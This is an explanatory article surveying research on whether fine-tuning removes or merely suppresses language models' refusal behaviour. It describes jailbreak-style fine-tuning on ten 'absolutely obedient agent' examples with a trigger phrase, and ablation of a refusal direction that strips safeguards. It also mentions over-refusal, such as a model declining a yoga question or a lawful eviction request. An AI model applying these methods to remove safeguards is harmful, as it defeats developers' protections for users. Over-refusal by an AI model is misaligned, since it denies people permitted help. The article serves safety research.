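# Does fine-tuning remove a language model's safety behavior or only suppress it?

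## How safety behavior is lost, and how to tell suppression from removal

Chat assistants refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or instructions for making a weapon, because developers train the underlying language model to do so. Companies and individual users often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on their own data. Afterwards, the model may answer requests it used to refuse, even if the new data contained nothing harmful. This loss of trained safety behavior through later fine-tuning is called safety erosion.

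A model whose safety training has eroded behaves much like one that was never trained to refuse. The later training may have destroyed the mechanism that produced the refusals, or it may have left the mechanism in place and only reduced its effect on the output. A developer who wants the refusals back has to repeat the safety training if the mechanism is gone, but if it remains, a small intervention might restore them, and perhaps also other good behavior that nobody has thought to test.

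### Teaching a model to refuse, and training it further

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse harmful requests, although *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that pretrained models already refuse between 15 and 48% of them.

Safety training comes next. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name two techniques as the most common. In instruction tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, and for harmful requests the example answer is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. The result is the original model, the one a developer releases. All this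 work may change rather little inside. Jain and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning*, compared three methods of safety training and found that each made only minimal changes to the weights of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. (Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that fix how a model computes.)

Whoever fine-tunes the original model usually does so by supervised fine-tuning. The training set consists of requests $u_i$, each with a target answer $a_i$ and perhaps a system prompt $s_i$, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Starting from weights $\theta$, training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the target answers most probable:

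$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

This formula has no term that preserves earlier behavior. If the data contain no harmful requests, whether the model still refuses them does not affect its score.

Many experiments on safety erosion use LoRA (Hu et al., 2021), a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices, whose product it adds to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has almost 17 million entries, a rank-16 LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers. On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Deleting the LoRA matrices restores the original model, but this does not show that fine-tuning only suppressed the safety behavior. The fine-tuned model computes with the sum of the original weights and the LoRA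 product, and that sum can lack something the original weights had.

### Counting refusals

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer. Researchers use this measure, or a similar one, even when no one has attacked the model.

Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult. The simplest method searches the output for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used such a list and also had a second model classify each output as safe or unsafe, because an output without these phrases can still be gibberish or harmless. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness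 rate counts only answers that score 5, so it is stricter than most versions of attack success rate (ASR).

These numbers are also noisy. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. They also found that the automatic judge counted some essentially innocuous answers as fulfilling a request for hate speech. A difference of a few percentage points between two models, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

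### The finding of 2023

Qi and colleagues reported an effect far too large for noise to explain. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on three kinds of data. The first consisted of 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The second consisted of ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out tasks. The third was benign data from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning. The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

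| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service, and on Llama 2 it took five updates of the weights. Those five updates largely undid safety training for which developers had used thousands or millions of examples. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. They suggested that fine-tuning on benign data might weaken safety through forgetting or through a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but they tested neither explanation.

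Benign fine-tuning also weakens refusal in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. One Llama 3.1 model refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. After 200 training steps on Alpaca, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. When it was trained for 200 steps on school mathematics problems instead, it still refused.

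The speed of the collapse raised the question of whether fine-tuning only suppresses safety behavior, because five updates seem too few to remove what so much training produced. This is only an intuition, and the speed is also consistent with removal. If safety training changed the model only slightly, five updates could be enough to undo the change.

### Two ends of a range

If fine-tuning suppresses a safety behavior, the model stops showing it but keeps the mechanism that produced it, which can be reactivated. If fine-tuning removes the behavior, that mechanism is gone too, and developers have to teach the behavior again from scratch.

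If fine-tuning only suppressed the model's refusals, a small change to its internal state or further training on an unrelated subject may bring them back, even though neither teaches the model anything about harm. A few safety examples should also restore refusals, even for kinds of requests the examples don't cover. If fine-tuning removed the refusals, small changes to the model's internal state should not restore them. The model should need as many safety examples as a comparable model that never had safety training, and should generalize from them no better.

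A real model can fall anywhere between suppression and removal, and one run of fine-tuning may move it from one toward the other. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this shift in small models trained on an artificial grammar. When fine-tuned on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules, the models soon stopped producing the other half. But they could still interpret an omitted rule correctly when it appeared in their input, and this ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

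The behavior and its internal representation were lost for different reasons. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate $\eta$, the size of each update, the time until the behavior vanished scaled as $1/\eta$, as expected when updates all push in the same direction. The time until the representation decayed scaled as $1/\eta^2$, which is characteristic of random fluctuations accumulating. A penalty that pulled the weights back toward their starting values delayed or prevented the loss of the representation but did not affect the loss of the behavior. The behavior also went first in a model trained on English and French text and then on English alone. Its French output broke down within the first 100 steps, and its internal representation of French began to decay only after that.

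None of these models had any safety training, and results from an artificial grammar can't be used to predict the step at which a commercial chat model would pass from one stage to the next. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also describes fine-tuning as shifting and distorting the internal patterns that carry refusal, which is more than suppression but well short of removal. The useful question for any given model is therefore how much of its safety behavior is left, and researchers have five ways to find out.

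### Reading the internal signal

As a model processes a request, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the probe succeeds on a fine-tuned model, the model's activations still contain information that distinguishes the two.

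Cao and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They fitted probes on the original models, froze them, and applied them to all 138 fine-tuned versions. Freezing matters because a newly fitted probe would show only that the information exists somewhere in the model. At the last token of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the models that still refused.

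This rules out one account of safety erosion, in which the model loses track of which requests are harmful. It is much weaker evidence that safety training survives, because the ability to recognize harmful requests may not come from safety training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pretrained models with their chat versions and found that harmfulness was already readable before any safety training and did not become systematically more readable after it. In all 18 pairs, training strengthened the step in which MLP blocks push the output toward words of refusal. In a similar control in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), the safety-trained models scored only 0.026 to 0.043 higher than their pretrained counterparts. A fine-tuned model could therefore lose everything it gained from safety training and still pass the probe test at the request.

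A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than harm. Cao and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, and the probes were weaker on requests from other sources, even in the original models. The model also may not use a signal that a probe can read, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. A probe's failure can also mislead. Just before the answer, the frozen probe found 38% of the separation and a newly fitted one recovered 67%, so part of what looked lost had only moved.

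### Intervening on the signal

Activation steering goes further than reading: it changes the activations and watches the output. For refusals the standard tool is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues extracted from 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at a given layer $l$ and a given token position $i$ after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

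$$\mathbf{r}_{l,i} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{l,i}^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{l,i}^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

Each bar marks an average over the 128 instructions of that kind. The subtraction gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The chosen vector $\mathbf{r}$ is the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behavior the least.

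There are two things to do with it. Adding it, $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$, moves the activations toward what the model computes for a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues added it at the layer it came from and at all token positions. Projecting it out,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one, deletes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone. With only two numbers per token, $\mathbf{x} = (3, 2)$ and $\mathbf{r} = (4, 0)$, adding gives $(7, 2)$ and projecting out gives $(0, 2)$. They projected it out at every layer. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. With the direction added, they refused harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

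Researchers can test a model whose refusals have weakened by taking the refusal direction from the original model and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations. If refusals return, the later layers can still turn that internal state into a refusal, so fine-tuning must have disrupted an earlier step. Unlike a probe, this test provides causal evidence.

As the yoga example shows, an intervention that makes a model refuse everything also brings its attack success rate to zero, so the test means little unless the model still answers harmless requests. The vector also carries information from the original model into the fine-tuned one, so it may supply what fine-tuning removed. A pretrained model without safety training is a good control, since *SafeEvo* found small refusal circuits, with under 1% of the parameters, even in pretrained models. If the vector makes that model refuse too, refusals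 in the fine-tuned model don't show that anything from safety training remains. If the vector fails to restore refusals, the safety behavior may still be there, because there is evidence that refusal in some models depends on several directions.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest test changes the model's input text without editing its weights or activations. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a fixed prefix in front of models that had stopped refusing after benign fine-tuning, and some of the refusals returned. They reasoned that the prefix contains no knowledge about safety, so the models must have kept that knowledge through fine-tuning.

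The argument holds only to the extent that the prefix contains no information about refusing. If a prompt asks the model to turn down dangerous requests, any model that follows instructions and recognizes danger can do so, even without safety training. The natural control is to give the same prompt to a model that was trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse. Without that control, a positive result shows that the model can refuse, but not that its old refusals are still there.

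A prompt may also trigger refusal through a different mechanism from the one that fine-tuning disabled. Arditi and colleagues found an example in Llama-2-7b-Chat. After they removed the refusal direction from the model's weights, the attack success rate was 79.9% without a system prompt and 22.6% with the default one. The prompt prevented most of the harmful answers even though the model could no longer represent that direction.

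### Measuring relearning

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus faced a version of this problem in the 1880s, with himself as the subject. He wanted to know whether a list of syllables that he could no longer recite had left any trace. As *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* explains, he timed how long he needed to learn the list again and compared that with the first time. The proportion of effort he was spared is the savings. For a language model, with training examples in place of time, it becomes

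$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{examples to relearn}}{\text{examples to learn from scratch}}$$

A value near 1 means that almost everything was still there. At 0 the earlier training gives no advantage.

Fast recovery is weak evidence of suppression unless a comparable model that never had safety training learns to refuse much more slowly. Suppose an eroded model refuses again after 10 safety examples. If the comparison model needs 500 examples to reach the same level, savings are 1 − 10/500 = 0.98, and the refusals were evidently suppressed. If the comparison model needs only 12, savings are 1 − 10/12 = 0.17, and the quick recovery shows mainly that refusing is easy to learn. Studies of repaired models have mostly left out this control.

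Relearning studies outside safety show how to design a proper control. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small Qwen model invented facts, such as the element belonging to a made-up creature. In a matched control, the model saw the same names and answers equally often but never together. After further training on other facts had partly erased the invented ones, the model relearned them about 0.7 updates sooner than it learned the controls. A new fact took just under four updates, so the saving was about 18%. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language, trained them on another until they lost the first, and then retrained them on the first. These models relearned it 14% faster than models without that history, and they kept an advantage even over models that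 had lost a related language instead. Both effects are real but small. Luo and colleagues found much larger savings for the more abstract rules in their artificial grammar, so there is no standard figure to expect for refusals.

Low savings in relearning do not prove removal either. Luo and colleagues found that the simplest rules of their grammar took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even though the model still represented them, because retraining first had to undo active suppression of those rules. Similarly, a model whose safety behavior has eroded may have learned to begin every answer by agreeing to the request, and unlearning that also takes examples. For safety, the fairest comparison is therefore with a model that has had the same instruction tuning and later fine-tuning but no safety training.

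### Watching for return without safety training

Animals that have stopped responding to a signal sometimes start again without further training. Pavlov noted this, and *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) treats it, along with savings (faster relearning), as evidence that the memory outlasted the behavior. A model's weights do not change while it is idle, so the equivalent test is to train it further on unrelated data and see whether refusals reappear. If they do, the new data cannot have taught them. This avoids the main weakness of relearning experiments, which is that the examples used to reveal the old behavior could just as well have created it.

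Zhou saw a mild form of such a return. While the model trained on other facts, its preference for the answers it had learned earlier fell for roughly the first 100 steps and then partly recovered, even though none of the old facts had appeared again.

For refusals, ASR can fall even when the safety behavior has not returned. A model damaged by further training may produce nonsense, which a careless judge will not count as a harmful answer. One of Zhou's harsher training recipes damaged the model so badly that accuracy on both learned and never-learned facts dropped to chance, and Zhou discarded the result. Cao and colleagues label incoherent text separately for this reason. They also found that the random seed alone could change harmful compliance by as much as 26 points between two runs on identical data, so refusals that reappear in a single run could be due to chance. The "unrelated" data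 also need checking, because large instruction datasets often include a few polite refusals, and Qi and colleagues broke models' safety behavior with only ten examples. Running the same extra training on a model without safety training would catch most of these errors. If that model also starts refusing, the refusals came from the data or from pretraining.

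## A Llama 2 model that lost its refusals to ten examples and regained them with ten

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, repeated one of the 2023 experiments on safety erosion and then tried to reverse the damage. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat and ten identity examples by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, which recast the model as an "absolutely obedient agent", or AOA. In one example, a user asks for something funny about cats, and the model introduces itself as AOA and tells a joke. Zheng and colleagues trained the model on all ten examples at once and did this ten times, so its weights changed only ten times.

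They tested the model on AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, and put the phrase "AOA, execute my instruction" before each one. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% before the training and 99.8% after.

For the repair, the researchers gave the original model ten instructions from a different collection, and it refused all ten. They then trained the obedient model on those refusals, again for ten passes, which lowered its attack success rate (ASR) to 0.77%. The model's safety score had fallen from 100% to 0% and now returned to about 99%. The repair examples did not include the AOA phrase, yet the repaired model refused test requests that did, such as one for bomb-making instructions.

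Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that ten examples could erase a Llama 2 model's safety training, and restoring its refusals with ten examples seemed to confirm that the training had survived. They call this kind of suppression "spurious forgetting."

### Knowing an answer and giving it

Zheng and colleagues divide a model's performance into two parts:

$$\text{Task Performance} = \text{Task Alignment} + \text{Underlying Knowledge}$$

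"Alignment" here means the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task, which is narrower than its meaning in AI safety. A model that has read a person's biography may store the birthday and still fail to give it when asked, because it has only learned to continue biographies. The plus sign is only an approximation of how the two parts combine, since a model that lacks either one will mostly fail. In spurious forgetting, the model loses task alignment but keeps the knowledge.

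This idea is hard to test on real language models because nobody knows exactly what they learned or when. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on facts about invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and work city.

| Stage | Training data | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Biographies of 100,000 people | The facts |
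| Old task | Questions about people from those biographies | How to answer questions |
| New task | Questions about 20,000 other people | The facts about those people |
| Recovery test | Half of the old questions, once each | How to answer the old questions again |

By the end of the old task, the model answered almost every question about the first group correctly. Within 150 steps of starting the new task, its accuracy on those questions fell to about 10%, and it stayed low for the rest of the 62,500-step training.

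To test whether the facts could be recovered, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model saved throughout training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of the new task recovered to nearly 100%, and the final copy recovered to 96%. These figures count only complete, exact answers, while the initial collapse was measured by the probability of an answer's first token. The different measures do not explain the gap between the collapse and the recovery, since the final model's accuracy on the old task without retraining was 11%.

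### Why testing on the other half matters

Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Had they tested it on the same questions they used for retraining, it could have scored well by learning the answers again. One invented person's details can't be inferred from another's, and with 67,200 possible birthdays, 300 universities and 200 birth cities, a model that had lost the facts would almost never guess right. So although retraining could teach the model how to answer, its correct answers to the held-back questions had to come from facts it still stored.

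Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied the same logic to unlearning, which is training meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. They retrained "unlearned" models on 628 of the supposedly deleted facts and tested them on 157 others. For facts from pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. As a control, they retrained a model in the same way on part of a set of random birthdays it had never seen. Its accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

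Their biography result may not extend to safety. When the models had learned the facts in a separate fine-tuning stage instead of in pretraining, two of the three unlearning methods left less than 35% recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, and ordinary fine-tuning isn't meant to delete anything. But safety training is a form of fine-tuning, so refusals may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

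### Why refusals are a harder case

The ten repair examples all teach much the same answer, some version of "I cannot", and a model that learns to give it to a question about false alibis may well give it to a question about bombs. The test requests were new, but they tested the same habit the examples taught. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit of their method, which does not work for general skills such as coding, where learning one part helps with the rest.

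A model may also need very little training to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave harmful requests to the pretrained version of Llama 2, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When they supplied the first few words of a refusal for the model to continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. Ordinary text often continues a refusal harmlessly, so the model had already learned this pattern in pretraining. Ten examples that make "I cannot" a likely opening could therefore produce most of the repair, even in a model with no safety training left to reactivate. The examples would also have to teach the model when to use that opening, which the experimenters decided themselves in this test.

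Zheng and colleagues did not report whether the repaired model still answered harmless requests. They tested it only on harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. This is a real concern because one of their ten examples asked how to *legally* evict a tenant, and the original model refused to explain how to do it *illegally*. The repair therefore included training the model to refuse a lawful request.

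The experiment had no control in which a comparable model without safety training was trained on the same ten refusals, so the Llama 2 model's quick recovery may show only that refusing is easy to teach.

The two experiments also differ in what survived. The biography model kept its facts, which it had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the old task had taught it only how to answer questions about them. The recovery test retrained the model on more than 100,000 questions, enough to teach question-answering again from the beginning, so it gives no evidence that anything from the earlier fine-tuning survived. Safety training corresponds to that earlier fine-tuning. A chat model could keep everything that pretraining taught it about harm, lose what safety training added, and still count as a case of spurious forgetting.

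The amount of new data also matters. In further runs, Zheng and colleagues found little forgetting when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, and more as the tasks grew. Llama 2 lost its refusals after fine-tuning on ten short conversations, so the biography model is at best a partial guide to what happened there.

### What happens to the weights

Zheng and colleagues looked in the weights for the cause of the collapse. For each stretch of training, they subtracted the starting weights from the final ones to get the update, and extracted the main directions in which it had moved the weights. The angle between two updates shows how much these directions overlap. It is near 0 degrees when both updates lie in the same space and near 90 degrees when they have almost no direction in common.

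During the first 150 steps of the new task, the weights moved in nearly the same space as they had during the old task. Later steps used a very different space, especially in the layers closest to the input. Errors on the old questions rose sharply during the first 150 steps while errors on the new ones fell, which suggests that those steps reversed the old task's changes. The angles between the spaces alone can't distinguish reversing those changes from extending them, because an update and its exact opposite lie in the same space.

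To explain how knowledge could survive all this, Zheng and colleagues analyzed a simplified network. Suppose a layer turns its input $\mathbf{X}$ into $\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{X}$, and training adds an update $\Delta\mathbf{W}$ that is orthogonal to the existing weights, so that $\mathbf{W}^\top\Delta\mathbf{W} = 0$. The output then shifts by $\Delta\mathbf{Y} = \Delta\mathbf{W}\mathbf{X}$, and

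$$\mathbf{Y}^\top \Delta\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{W}^\top\Delta\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{X} = 0.$$

The shift is at right angles to everything the layer produced before. If the old outputs for two people were $(3, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, the update could turn them into $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 4)$. Later layers that work only when the second number is zero will now produce errors, but the first numbers, 3 and 5, still distinguish the two people.

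This shows how a model could lose performance without losing knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that the biography model did so in this way. The proof covers a stack of linear layers without attention, and it assumes that updates are orthogonal to the weights, whereas the measured angles are between updates.

A later study tested a related explanation by intervening on the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, also used invented biographies, and they began with a minimal model of memory. Each fact $i$ has a key, the internal pattern that the model uses to look it up:

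$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All keys share the part $\mu$, only fact $i$ has the part $e_i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much they have in common. When the model learns new facts, the shared part carries the correction over to the old ones. To a good approximation, the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact moves at the same rate,

$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B,$$

where $\bar\delta_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Because the old facts all move together, the differences between them survive. But the whole group moves toward the new answers, and the model stops producing the old ones.

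When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift from a transformer trained on biographies, the collapse disappeared. The old facts could return even while the model was trained only on new ones. Smaller changes specific to each fact also built up over time and caused lasting losses. Suppression happened faster than removal, as it did in Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar.

When the new answers were spread across the model's whole vocabulary instead of concentrated in one part of it, the large common shift did not appear and only the slow loss remained. The identity examples may resemble the concentrated case, since all five sample answers from the obedient Llama model begin with the same statement that it is AOA. But Palit and colleagues studied facts, and nobody has shown that refusals disappear through the same kind of shift.

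### Freezing the bottom layers

If the harmful changes start in the bottom layers and build up from there, freezing those layers should limit them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the biography model by freezing the lowest layers and the input embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. They compared freezing with several established methods for reducing forgetting. In every run in the table, the model reached at least 99% on the new task.

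| Method | Accuracy on the old task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% |
| Best established method that stores no old data | 23% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44% |
| 20% of the old questions mixed into training | 77% |
| 50% of the old questions mixed into training | 81% |

Freezing quadrupled accuracy on the old task without any old data. The model still couldn't use much of its knowledge, since the recovery test had brought back 96% even after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in old questions worked far better, but it requires the old questions, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's chat model rarely has the original safety data.

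The right number of layers to freeze depends on the task. In a test where Llama 3 learned ten batches of new facts in sequence, freezing one layer after the first batch raised average accuracy from 62% to 71%. Freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%, because the model learned less well. Freezing may also do little to make the old behavior sturdier. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) estimated how many opening tokens of an answer stay reliably fitted to the old task. For a small Qwen model on a text classification task, it was 2.9 tokens with freezing and 2.8 without.

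Zheng and colleagues also froze layers of Llama-2-7b-Chat while training it on the ten identity examples. The ASR was 79.6% with three layers frozen and 1.15% with six. They present this as evidence of spurious forgetting, not as a defense against attackers, who could leave the layers unfrozen. The evidence is ambiguous, because freezing six layers may have kept the model from learning the obedient identity at all. In the sample answers, the model with six frozen layers refuses in its usual style and never calls itself AOA.

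## Safety and skills that return without being retrained

Training on ten refusals restored the obedient Llama 2 model's safety, but this would be better evidence of suppression if safety had returned during unrelated training. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, unrelated tasks restored only other skills, such as classifying statements about monetary policy, although they write in their introduction that performance returned after training on ten safety examples "or irrelevant tasks".

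### Scores that fell to zero and rose again

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks of TRACE, a benchmark for models that learn one task after another. After each task, they tested the model on every task it had learned so far. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Most recent training task | Stance of Chinese posts (1st task) | Stance on monetary policy (2nd) | Meeting summaries (3rd) | Science questions (5th) |
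|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested task itself | 56.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 59.3 |
| Code completion (4th) | 44.1 | 37.1 | 70.0 | – |
| Science questions (5th) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.2 | 59.3 |
| Arithmetic (6th) | 41.8 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 24.5 |
| News simplification (8th) | 45.9 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 23.9 |

The monetary policy score rose from zero to 62% while the model trained on arithmetic. Arithmetic can't have taught it anything about central banks, so the skill must have survived. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because each figure averages three runs and a score of zero means all three scored zero.

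A score of exactly zero is strange, because a model that picked labels at random would get some right. Most likely, training on the science questions led the model to answer in a form the scoring program didn't accept, and training on the arithmetic task changed that form again. Zheng and colleagues show no sample outputs from these runs, so this is an inference, but their other results fit it. The score for meeting summaries, which gives partial credit for overlap with a reference text, hardly moved when the other two collapsed. When the researchers froze at least one of the bottom layers, both stance scores stayed above 47% after the science questions. And when Llama 3 learned ten batches of facts in sequence, all in a similar format, its accuracy on the first batch fell from 99.8% to 21.2% and never rose by more than one point at any step.

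Not every skill came back. The science score fell to 24.5% during the arithmetic task and stayed near 24% until the end.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found that some losses reversed and others lasted. They fine-tuned three chat models on general instructions, school mathematics, medical multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 67.1% to 55.3% during training on the medical questions, then recovered to 64.5% during reading comprehension. Llama-3.1-8B also recovered, from 15.0% to 24.6%, slightly above where it had started. Qwen3-4B fell from 76.6% to 44.1% and then to 40.4%.

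### Why learning one thing can restore another

Researchers noticed spontaneous recovery in neural networks long before chat models existed. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) analyzed a network that learned a set of associations and then partly lost them while learning new ones. Retraining the network on some of the old associations also improved its recall of the others.

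Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, explain this effect with linear networks, and two weights are enough to show it. Suppose a network with weights $(a, b)$ learns to output 2 for the input $(1, 0)$ and 4 for the input $(1, 1)$. Its outputs for these inputs are $a$ and $a + b$, so the only correct weights are $(2, 2)$.

Now suppose that forgetting moves the weights to $(5, 3)$. The outputs become 5 and 8, which are too high by 3 and 4. Both weights contributed equally to the second error, so retraining on the second association alone lowers them equally until they add up to 4, at $(3, 1)$. The second output is then correct, and the error on the first has fallen from 3 to 1, although retraining did not include the first association.

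This doesn't always work. If forgetting moves the weights to $(1, 5)$, the same retraining takes them to $(0, 4)$, and the error on the first association grows from 1 to 2. But in both cases retraining brings the weights closer to their original values, $(2, 2)$. This always happens in such a network, because retraining moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the relearned association, and the original weights satisfy it too.

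Stone and Jupp proved that if forgetting adds random noise to the weights, relearning some associations is more likely than not to improve the others. For two weights and random associations, the probability is 0.68. It approaches 1 as networks grow, if the number of associations grows in proportion. People can show the effect too, although not all studies of human memory have found it. In one experiment, participants learned the letter positions on a scrambled keyboard and forgot many of them. When they relearned some, they also recovered others.

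The benefit depends on the ratio of relearned associations to weights. In a network with 100 weights, relearning 50 of 100 associations removes half the error on the other 50, on average. With 1,000 weights, relearning 90 associations removes only 9% of the error on the rest. Llama-2-7b-Chat has about seven billion weights, so if the same rule held, relearning ten refusals would restore almost nothing this way. The repair more likely worked through ordinary generalization, which Stone and Jupp treat as a different effect.

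The result also depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that if forgetting shrinks all weights toward zero instead of adding noise, relearning some associations makes the others worse on average. Fine-tuning instead moves the weights toward values that fit the new data, so neither theorem applies directly to a chat model.

### Training on something unrelated

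In free-lunch learning, the network practices part of what it forgot. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, asked whether training on an entirely new task could also help. Their argument is geometric. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the change in the weights that caused the forgetting, and let $\mathbf{u}$ point from the original weights to weights that solve the new task. Training on the new task then moves the weights in the direction $\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}$. This brings them closer to the original weights at first if

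$$(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})\cdot\mathbf{v} \;=\; \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \|\mathbf{v}\|^2 \;<\; 0.$$

In a space with very many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is small and the condition nearly always holds. Moving the weights to the new solution then undoes part of the old change.

The benefit is limited because the weights soon pass the point closest to the original weights and then move away. If the new solution is ten times as far from the original weights as forgetting had moved them, the squared distance to the original weights shrinks by only about 1% before it grows again.

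Harvey and Stone tested this on a network with 100 hidden units. It learned 100 pairs of binary patterns, partly lost them while training on five new pairs, and then trained on five more. In 63.4% of 380 runs, the network did better on the original pairs after one pass through the last five than before it. After the fifth pass, fewer than half of the runs still showed an improvement. When they caused the forgetting with random noise instead, most runs still showed an improvement throughout all 50 passes. They counted only how many runs improved, not by how much.

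Fine-tuning resembles the first version of this experiment, where the recovery was brief. The geometry could explain at most a small, temporary return of refusals in a chat model. It can't easily explain the monetary policy score, which rose by 62 points and was still at 56% two tasks later.

### Elasticity: a drift away from safety

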